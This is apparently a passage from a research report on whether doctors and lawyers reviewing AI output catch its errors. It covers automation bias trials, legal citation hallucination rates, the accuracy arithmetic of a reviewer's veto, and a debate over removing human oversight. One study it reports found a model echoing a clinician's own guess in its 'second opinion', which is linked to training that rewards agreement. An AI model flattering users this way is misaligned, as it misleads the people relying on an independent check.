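The direction of the drop from 92% to 34.8% is believable, but its size is uncertain because it rests on very few decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about 17% to 53%, and if three more physicians had kept their answers, the figure would have been 48%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations themselves, and those who already doubted their first answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The researchers also told the physicians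 not to consult anything else, whereas a clinician at work can look up a second guideline.

Showing the model's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a biased answer from a model often did no better than on their first attempt, and some did worse. Showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, but they agree with the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. If so, professionals' checks are weakest on difficult questions, where they are most likely to want help.

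### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

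Three assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each physician had received. The physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If performance on the other three was unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice the average loss.

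The trial does not show how much of that loss came from deference, because its comparison group had correct advice. On those three cases, the physicians with flawed advice both lost good help and received bad help. A third group with no model would have separated these effects. The trial does show that wrong advice was still harmful when physicians had 20 hours of training, twelve minutes per case and freedom to ignore the model.

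In the experiment closest to the dizzy patient's case, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area to answer 18 patient portal messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, which summarises the study without naming the model, reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

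Each bad draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. A doctor sued over one of those replies could therefore argue that most of her colleagues would have sent it too. Where courts still judge doctors by customary practice, that would be a serious defence, and the patient might receive no compensation.

Twenty physicians in a simulation are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and no real patient depended on their replies. Doctors might read more carefully at work, or less carefully because their inboxes are longer and a patient is usually waiting.

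*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) examined the effect of time pressure in an experiment with images instead of text. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In 7% of consultations, wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the experts then relied on the AI more and their resulting errors were larger.

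### How doctors edit drafts

Counting edits is a cheaper way to study review, and hospitals can do it with records they already hold. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft from GPT-4o, and telling GPT-4o how to revise its draft. Other doctors in the group rated the answers without knowing how they had been written.

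The drafts were mostly good. Raters found edited drafts and drafts revised by instruction more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than answers written from scratch. Harmful ratings were rare, with 14 for answers from scratch, seven for edited drafts and five for those revised by instruction. A hospital would get the best replies on average by using the drafts.

The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly (23.6%). They corrected one that falsely assured patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, and another that told patients to fast for six hours when two would do. But doctors also let through advice they would not have given themselves. One left unchanged a draft that allowed patients to wash their hair after one week, though he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". He said he had "edited only where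 there was strong disagreement".

Doctors may be tempted to leave drafts unedited because nearly all of the time saved came from doing so. Writing an answer took 52 seconds on average, and handling a draft took 28. Drafts that the doctor edited took 50 seconds, while those left unedited took about 21. That is enough time to read sixty words and agree with them, but not to look anything up or ask a patient a question.

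Live use looks different at first sight. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots used few of the AI drafts they were offered and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI-generated replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and that correcting them could add to the doctors' work.

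Those clinicians plainly weren't approving everything unread, but frequent editing is poor evidence that they catch errors. In the Indian study, the doctors made 63 deletions to shorten the drafts and 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. A clinician can trim the reply to the dizzy patient, add his name, soften the tone and still send him the same bad advice. A hospital that reports an editing rate of 80% to its board still does not know how many errors its doctors found.

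### When both make the same mistake

Review works best when the reviewer and the model make mistakes in different places. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a late 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* arguing that clinicians and chatbots often make mistakes in the same places, and that their reasoning errors add up instead of cancelling out.

The counts from Chanda and colleagues allow a rough check of that argument. CORA was wrong in 9% of the decisions where the physician's first answer was right (48 of 521), and in 20% of those where the first answer was wrong (44 of 215). If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 27 times rather than 44. Presumably some questions were hard for both. The physician's final answer was also wrong in all 44 cases, so physicians corrected a wrong first answer only when CORA had given the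 right one.

Professionals may be less likely to notice a model's error when they share the bias behind it. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which language models showed the same cognitive biases as practising doctors, often more strongly. The dizzy patient, for example, mentions a new tablet that is known to cause dizziness, and both the model and a busy clinician can easily blame the tablet and look no further. The clinician then becomes more confident because the draft agrees with her first thought, although she has learned nothing new about the patient.

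A reviewer is more likely to notice a model's error if it is one that no human would make, such as a dose in the wrong units. Multiplying the model's error rate by the doctor's miss rate will usually underestimate the share of bad advice that gets through.

### Four kinds of legal error

Lawyers' best-known failures involve invented citations, which are the easiest errors to check. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls the invention of cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". It argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. The memo about the tenant's thirty days' notice could therefore cite a real authority and still be wrong, for example because that authority is out of date or applies only in another jurisdiction.

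| Error | In the tenant's memo | How a lawyer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The appeal decision does not exist | Search for it in a legal database |
| Misread authority | The decision is real but concerns commercial leases | Read it and compare the facts |
| Omission | The memo leaves out a newer statute that shortens the notice period | Research the question afresh |
| Wrong emphasis | The memo mentions only in its last line that the landlord can serve a new notice tomorrow | Know what matters to this client |

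The checks are listed from least to most work. A clerk can do the first in minutes without knowing any housing law. The last two require a lawyer who could have written the memo herself, and, as with the missing question about vomiting, nothing on the page prompts her to look.

Most measurements cover the first two kinds. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 for comparison, and checked the answers by hand. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in the legal products, figures that are now mainly of historical interest. The products did better than GPT-4, but their makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations altogether. Lawyers still rely on such tools without checking them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 case in which a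 person who had written several court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Newer measurements do not show steady improvement. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations were false with the earliest models. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Damien Charlotin credits better models and tools for the recent fall in court cases about invented citations. He may be right about 2026, but up to the end of 2025 newer default models did not always produce fewer invented citations.

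Even a low rate of false citations matters in a long document. If each citation had an independent 1.23% chance of being false, a brief with 30 citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − 0.9877³⁰). At 6.57%, the chance would be 87%. False citations probably cluster in some briefs, so the real chances are somewhat lower.

A model that cites more law can also get a larger share of it wrong. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) counted every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers. OpenAI's o3 made 681 mentions, of which 34.7% were false. The older GPT-4o made 103, of which 11.7% were false. When the researchers supplied examples and the relevant law, o3's rate fell to 22.8%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

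Models can also rely on real law that is out of date. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian contract law. They were confident and mostly reliable on settled principles and older cases, but confident wrong answers peaked at 31.7% on recent statutory changes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. A lawyer who looks up the citation in such an answer will find a real provision or decision, so she will catch the error only if she already knows that Parliament has changed the rule or checks whether it has.

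### Has anyone tested lawyers?

Courts rely on lawyers' signatures, but no one appears to have published an experiment that plants errors in a model's legal draft and measures how many of them practising lawyers catch. Such a test would be simple to run. Liu and colleagues built a very similar test for software instead of lawyers, using 1,300 passages with more than 1,100 faulty citations. Their best system found 84.4% of the faults but also raised many false alarms.

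The closest experiment involved court files and law students. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied Los Angeles debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Only about 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the creditor has met the legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case.

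The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, awarded less in 10%, and required corrections first in 32%. As far as the study indicates, no language model had helped decide those cases, so hurried people also miss errors when they work without one.

They then asked 66 law students to review such cases with or without an assistant that supports each recommendation with a quote from the file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The improvement was greatest when the task involved searching many pages.

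This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Everything a reviewer needed was in a file of about 55 pages, the requirements formed a fixed list, and the assistant could point to the exact line. The tenant's lawyer has no such list. She must find out whether a statute or decision missing from the memo changes the answer, and links to the memo's sources will not help her do that.

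The Indian study also surveyed 380 law students about their habits. Those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified more often. This is self-reported, but it suggests a weakness in learning from experience. A lawyer who discovers an invented case learns to look up case names, but she can't learn from a misread statute that nobody notices.

### Do better models make review easier?

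Better models reduce the number of errors that reach clients and patients, even if reviewers become less alert. Suppose a model errs in ten drafts out of 100 and the reviewer catches half, so five bad drafts get through. If a better model errs in one draft out of 100 and the reviewer, now used to good drafts, catches only one error in five, then on average fewer than one bad draft in 100 gets through. These figures are invented, but the point holds for a wide range of others.

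The reviewer, however, now contributes very little. She caught one error in every 20 drafts in the first case, but has to read 500 to catch one in the second. It is hard to concentrate when errors are so rare, and hard for a clinic or law firm to justify the hours. Clients also learn less from her approval than they used to, because the safety of the advice depends little on her review.

The experiments can't show whether alertness falls that far, because errors were frequent in all of them. Researchers planted errors in 22% of the portal drafts and half of the flawed set of recommendations in Pakistan, and CORA was wrong in about 12% of decisions. Doctors who miss many errors at those rates are unlikely to do better when errors are rarer, but none of these studies tested that. The models were also older. Chanda and colleagues found that CORA scored 93.0% on a larger set of similar questions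 when it ran on GPT-5, so physicians using that version would have met fewer wrong answers, though they might also have resisted a smaller share of them.

Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document and drew them from less familiar cases, which may also make the remaining errors harder to find. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, which other courts had typically cited more than 500 times. The cases cited by one GPT-4o model had typically been cited 105 times. An experienced lawyer might notice from memory that something is odd about a famous case, but she has to look up an obscure one, so her workload can grow even as the error rate falls.

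Search functions and exact quotations make part of the review easier by letting the lawyer or doctor go straight to the passage, but they help less with finding omissions and wrong emphasis.

### Loss of skill

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and came as categories, not text, so the figures do not apply directly to language models.

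If reviewing depends on experience, and professionals gain experience by doing the work that models now do, then review could get worse over time. Choudhury and Chaudhry (2024) make this argument for medicine in *Large Language Models and User Trust*, a conceptual paper with no data. They worried less about established clinicians than about students who might never learn to work through a chart unaided.

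In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish endoscopists who had begun using a different kind of AI, software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the software, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. Looking for growths is also a more specific skill than judging a diagnosis, and it may fade faster.

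The best evidence from law points the other way, at least over a few hours. In a trial published in April 2026, four professors at the University of Minnesota divided about 100 law students into two groups. One used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo combining five legal sources on an unfamiliar subject, and the other wrote it unaided. Both then answered questions about the law and applied it to new facts, without AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study, reports that the students who had used AI wrote better first memos, understood the law no worse, and did better at applying it. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, discusses why this surprised the team in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

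The result is more persuasive because the professors had expected early use of AI to harm understanding. A clear first memo may have been better to learn from. But the trial could not show how working this way for five years would affect a junior lawyer, and the professors warn that skills may decline with long use.

In the last part of the trial, both groups had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with Gemini's help, and many of the memos got slightly worse. Stronger students were most at risk because AI tended to pull their work towards the average. They had written the memo themselves about an hour earlier and knew the facts and the law, so they were as well placed as any reviewer to notice a bad suggestion. Under time pressure, many of them still accepted changes that weakened good work.

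## Does a professional with a model give better advice than either alone?

A capable person and a capable model can produce worse work together than the person did alone, as happened when some of the Minnesota students revised their memos with Gemini. To find out how common this is, researchers have compared doctors who have a model with doctors who don't, and with the model alone. The first comparison shows whether doctors benefit from using a model. The second shows whether their final decision improves on the model's advice, as most professional rules assume it does. In the main experiments on written cases, doctors with a model have usually done better than doctors without one, but they have not done better than the model alone.

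### Three trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group a doctor was in.

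The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 percentage points worse to 8 better, so a modest benefit is still possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 had some human help, because the researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts and clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case. Its score of 92% also covered more than whether it got the diagnoses right. A doctor who named the right disease but left out a finding against it lost points. This may have favoured GPT-4, since language models usually list findings at length. But the doctors knew that they had to list them, and half had a language model open that could have supplied the list.

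Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test this explanation or the others its authors proposed, such as doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

The second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 doctors what to do for a patient rather than what was wrong. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those with only the usual sources. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, they also took longer and did not clearly outscore GPT-4 alone.

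Several of the same researchers then changed how doctors used the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the six diagnostic cases and the scoring with 70 doctors, who pasted each case into a customised GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before writing their own, while the other wrote theirs first and then asked the model for a second opinion. The system could also set the doctor's analysis beside the model's, mark where they disagreed and criticise both.

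Doctors scored 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave a second opinion, compared with 75% for answers written with the usual sources. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score. It had done about as well in the 2024 trial, so a better model does not explain the doctors' gain. The gain probably came from better working methods, although these doctors also had more experience with AI. The 75% came from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so those doctors also got a second look at each case, which alone may have helped.

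The order made no clear difference to the total score, but doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Second opinions improved this part of the answer in 52 cases and made it worse in 12.

The second opinions were also less independent than the researchers intended, even though they had told the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had answered first. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, links this to developers training models on human approval, which rewards agreement. A clinician who includes her own guess when asking for a second opinion, such as "dizzy, probably the new tablet", may get the same guess back.

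### Wider gaps with newer systems

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, ran a much larger test with 250 doctors at 98 Chinese institutions. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for nine difficult cases: three unaided, three with a search tool and three with an AI system called MedGPT Clinical Explorer. A panel of 20 senior doctors had already set out what an acceptable plan for each case had to cover.

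On a scale of 0 to 100, the doctors averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with the AI system. The system's own plans, in the same format, were shorter but scored 19 points higher than those of the doctors using it. Several of the researchers work for the company that developed the system. The score also measures what a plan mentions rather than how the patient fares, and an experienced surgeon may not write down a precaution that she would certainly take. Still, the doctors using the system left out much of what it would have included.

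The widest recent gap comes from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Earlier systems usually received all the facts at once. MAI-DxO starts with little information and simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to change their minds, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

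| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference sources | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | not given |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures and says a cheaper version of the system got 81% of the complex cases right. The test compared the system with individual doctors, but in a hospital, a generalist facing one of these cases would call a specialist. The journal chooses cases because they are unusual and have a known answer, so they cannot show how often the system would send a healthy person for unnecessary tests.

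In the simulation, another language model held the case file and released facts when the doctor or the system asked for them. If the dizzy patient had been one of these cases, anyone who asked about vomiting would have learned of it. A real patient might misunderstand the question, or fail to mention two days of vomiting because he had blamed it on a takeaway. The published scores also compare MAI-DxO with doctors working without it, so they do not show whether a doctor's review would have improved its diagnoses.

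### Real patients

Real hospital records are a harder test because they aren't written as puzzles. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), which appeared in *Science* in April 2026, compared OpenAI's o1 model with doctors on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Using the information available at triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one success, in which the model identified a patient's history of lupus as a possible explanation for the symptoms. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care. The model also received only text that hospital staff had written after seeing the patient.

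The best-known study of live care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult and others did not. The tool checked the record as the clinician filled it in and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

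These errors are faults in what the clinician did, and they were judged from the record. The tool may also have prompted clinicians to write fuller records, which would make their care look better than it was. When the clinics later asked patients how they felt, the two groups' answers did not differ by more than chance could explain. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit to the few who would not have recovered could easily be too small to detect in the average.

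Sumant Ranji raises a related concern in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, drawing on decades of work on improving hospitals, which traditionally assesses the structure, process and outcomes of care. Penda's results are good evidence that the process improved, but they leave open the effect on outcomes. They also come from an arrangement in which the model checked the clinician, whereas most professional rules describe the clinician checking the model. The study had no group of patients advised by the model alone, so it can't show what the clinicians added.

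### Lawyers and legal products

Legal researchers have mostly studied students. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave upper-level law students six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. The students worked with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a product that searches legal sources), or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. On five of the six tasks, they also raised productivity by 34% to 140%, depending on the tool and the task.

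Students using Vincent AI included about as much invented material in their work as students without AI, who also included some. Those using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but included more invented material. A tool like Vincent AI, which searches real sources, is therefore safer for the tenant's lawyer, even if its reasoning is slightly weaker.

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests models, compared AI products with practising lawyers on about 200 legal research questions. Lawyers working without AI scored 69%, and four products, one of them ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%. The comparison left out Westlaw and Lexis, the research services that many lawyers use most. It also did not test lawyers using the products, which is how lawyers are supposed to work.

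In 2023 Jonathan Choi and Schwarcz gave law exams to students with and without GPT-4, and to GPT-4 alone. With carefully written prompts, GPT-4 alone outscored both the average student without its help and the average student with it. This resembles what Goh and colleagues found in medicine, but the law exams supplied all the facts, and the students were not yet lawyers.

### When a veto lowers accuracy

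A professional who can overrule a model has a veto over its advice. The veto changes accuracy in a simple way:

final accuracy = model's accuracy + share of cases rescued − share of cases spoiled

Letting a professional overrule a model makes the advice more accurate only if she corrects the model's wrong advice more often than she replaces its right advice with wrong advice.

Improving on a model's drafts becomes harder for a reviewer as the model gets better. Suppose a model gets 90 drafts in 100 right and the reviewer repairs three of the ten bad ones. Her review does more harm than good if she spoils more than three of the 90 good drafts, or one in 30. If the model gets 98 in 100 right and she still repairs 30% of the bad ones, the limit falls to about one good draft in 160. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any reviewer.

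The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows the effect in real data. Their assistant, CORA, was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, while the physicians, who could overrule it, were right in 82.6%, about five percentage points lower. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they stuck to their own first choice.

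| Study | Professional alone | Professional with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 53 points | 66 points | about 85 points |

The studies used different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In each row, the result for the professional with the model falls between the results for the professional alone and the model alone.

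A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI generally did better than people alone. The combination also did better than the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but worse when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better at creating content. A lawyer and a model may therefore work together better on wording the letter to the tenant than on deciding whether her notice is valid.

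In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues used this evidence to argue against human oversight of many medical decisions. They wrote that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argued that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a human "in (or on) the loop" to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

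Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives two reasons why doctors would use a veto badly. The first is that people often distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The article reports that this aversion appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is that doctors may lose skill by relying on AI. The article also compares medicine to chess, where teams of people and computers beat computers alone for some years, but by 2017 computers played better without human help.

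Aversion is consistent with the evidence that doctors accept too much wrong advice, because the same doctor can reject correct advice as well. Chanda's physicians made both mistakes at about the same rate, so telling them to trust CORA more, or to trust it less, would only have exchanged one error for the other.

The argument gives strong reason to doubt that review always adds safety, but it is weaker as a prediction that doctors will make AI worse. The doctors in Everett's study scored far closer to the model than those in Goh's did, on the same cases and with a model of about the same ability, so the loss depends partly on how people use the system. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay dismisses a less favourable review of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, yet uses GPT-4's 92% score as evidence. Models have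 improved a great deal since then, which supports the claim that AI alone will do better than a doctor using AI, but doesn't show how well a doctor would work with a current model.

Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their interest is a reason to check which studies they selected, but it does not affect the veto arithmetic.

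### Replies to the argument

Critics most often reply that test cases come with the relevant facts already selected. Goh and colleagues gave this as a reason not to let a model diagnose without a doctor, since their cases did not test interviewing or data collection. Newer systems have partly addressed this objection. MAI-DxO chooses its own questions. In 159 simulated consultations, reviewers rated Google's conversational system AMIE favourably on drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. But real patients, unlike simulated ones working from a script, leave things out.

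In a better test, a system and a clinician would separately interview the same real patients, and researchers would compare the facts each collected and track the patients' outcomes. Microsoft plans a similar test at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. To test the veto as well, researchers would need to record what the system advised, what the doctor changed, and whether each change helped.

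Such a study should also grade the changes by how much harm they caused or prevented. Average accuracy gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a fatal one, so a doctor who introduces three minor errors and stops one lethal dose lowers the average, even though her review was worthwhile. Everett and colleagues call for this kind of assessment, which none of the scores in the table can provide.

The evidence from real patients is thinner and concerns narrower tasks. In a 2023 randomised trial cited in the *JAMA* essay, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This result is useful for patients, but the system had to adjust only one drug and could check its success against blood-sugar readings. A clinician who assesses a dizzy patient gets no comparable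 feedback by the next morning on whether she was right.

Another reply is that good advice depends on what the person wants. The tenant might rather bargain than fight, even with a strong defence, and can't make that choice from a score for legal accuracy. In the management trial, experts agreed beforehand on what a good answer contained, but a panel can't know what a particular patient is willing to put up with. Researchers could test whether people advised by a model feel that it understood their aims, and whether they regret their decisions a year later. Whose aims should count is a moral question, and both professions hold that the client's or patient's should. An adviser therefore has to ask about those aims, but this doesn't show that only a professional can ask.

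A dizzy patient needs blood pressure readings lying down and standing up, which a chatbot can't take. But a nurse could take them and enter the results, so the need for an examination supports having a person in the room more than it supports a doctor's veto. Researchers could measure how often an examination changes the advice. Emanuel and colleagues accept that AI can't yet perform physical procedures on its own, such as operating on patients or delivering babies.

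Researchers can partly test consent by asking patients what they understood of the risks and alternatives, and comparing explanations from a doctor with those from a model. Courts and legislatures have to decide whether a program's explanation can meet the legal requirements. Many patients may also prefer a person. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want "to be treated by an LLM" in an emergency room. Surveys could measure what patients want today, but their preferences could change if they learned that the model was more often right.

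The last reply is that someone must be answerable for the advice. No accuracy trial could refute this, because it concerns what the profession owes to people harmed by its advice. Current law and payment systems largely assume a supervising clinician, but a person or institution can be answerable without deciding every case. A hospital is responsible for its blood analyser's results even though no doctor repeats each measurement, and it could be responsible for a model's advice in the same way if the law allowed it. Researchers can investigate whether that would work by checking whether injured patients get explanations and compensation from institutions as reliably as they do when a named doctor has made the decision.

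## How can review be arranged so that it catches errors?

Suppose an endocrinologist judges from an ultrasound that a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to justify her decision and may be liable for a late diagnosis if the tool was right. In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues use this case to criticise the usual safeguard of having clinicians review and approve AI outputs, which the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend. They call it flawed because it assumes that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can also reliably detect and correct a complex system's errors. They also argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

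Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises a similar argument in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who call such oversight "symbolic reassurance". They add that a lone reviewer can miss harms that fall mainly on particular groups of patients, and they want the organisations that design and deploy the tools to bear more of the liability.

Review can't guarantee safety, as critics say, but a reviewer who catches half of a model's errors still prevents a lot of harm. The practical question is how many errors a given arrangement catches and what resources it requires. Duke Health's *Comment* reports four conditions that Davy van de Sande and two co-authors consider necessary for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. Time is the easiest of these to measure.

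### What two minutes per draft achieves

Suppose a clinic's model drafts 200 replies a day and 5% of them are materially wrong. A clinician spends two minutes on each draft and misses a third of the errors. These figures are assumptions, and the miss rate is half what Biro and colleagues measured in their portal experiment. The clinician catches six or seven of the ten wrong drafts each day. The other three or four reach patients, or more than 800 in a year of 250 working days. The reading takes six hours and forty minutes a day, so she finds about one error an hour.

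Now suppose that software flags the 50 riskiest drafts, which contain eight of the ten errors, and that the clinician misses fewer errors when she spends longer on each draft.

| What the clinician reads | Assumed share of errors missed | Minutes | Errors caught | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, for two minutes each | One third | 400 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 50 at random, for two minutes each | One third | 100 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
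| The 50 flagged, for two minutes each | One third | 100 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| The 50 flagged, for eight minutes each | One tenth | 400 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| The 50 flagged for five minutes each, the rest for one | One sixth of flagged, half of the rest | 400 | 7.7 | 2.3 |

Selective review can save most of the reviewer's time, or it can use the same time to catch more errors. In eight minutes a reviewer can telephone the dizzy patient and ask whether he has been vomiting, which is usually impossible in two. But the benefit depends on how many of the errors are in the flagged drafts. If the 50 flagged drafts contained only six of the ten errors, reading them for eight minutes each would miss 4.6 errors on average, which is worse than reading everything quickly. Under these assumptions, selective review catches more errors than quick review of every draft only if the software flags at least about three-quarters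 of them.

In the three middle rows, 150 replies a day also go out without a clinician reading them. That makes them autonomous advice, which many professional rules do not allow. In the last row, a clinician reads every draft, though some only briefly, so no reply goes out as autonomous advice.

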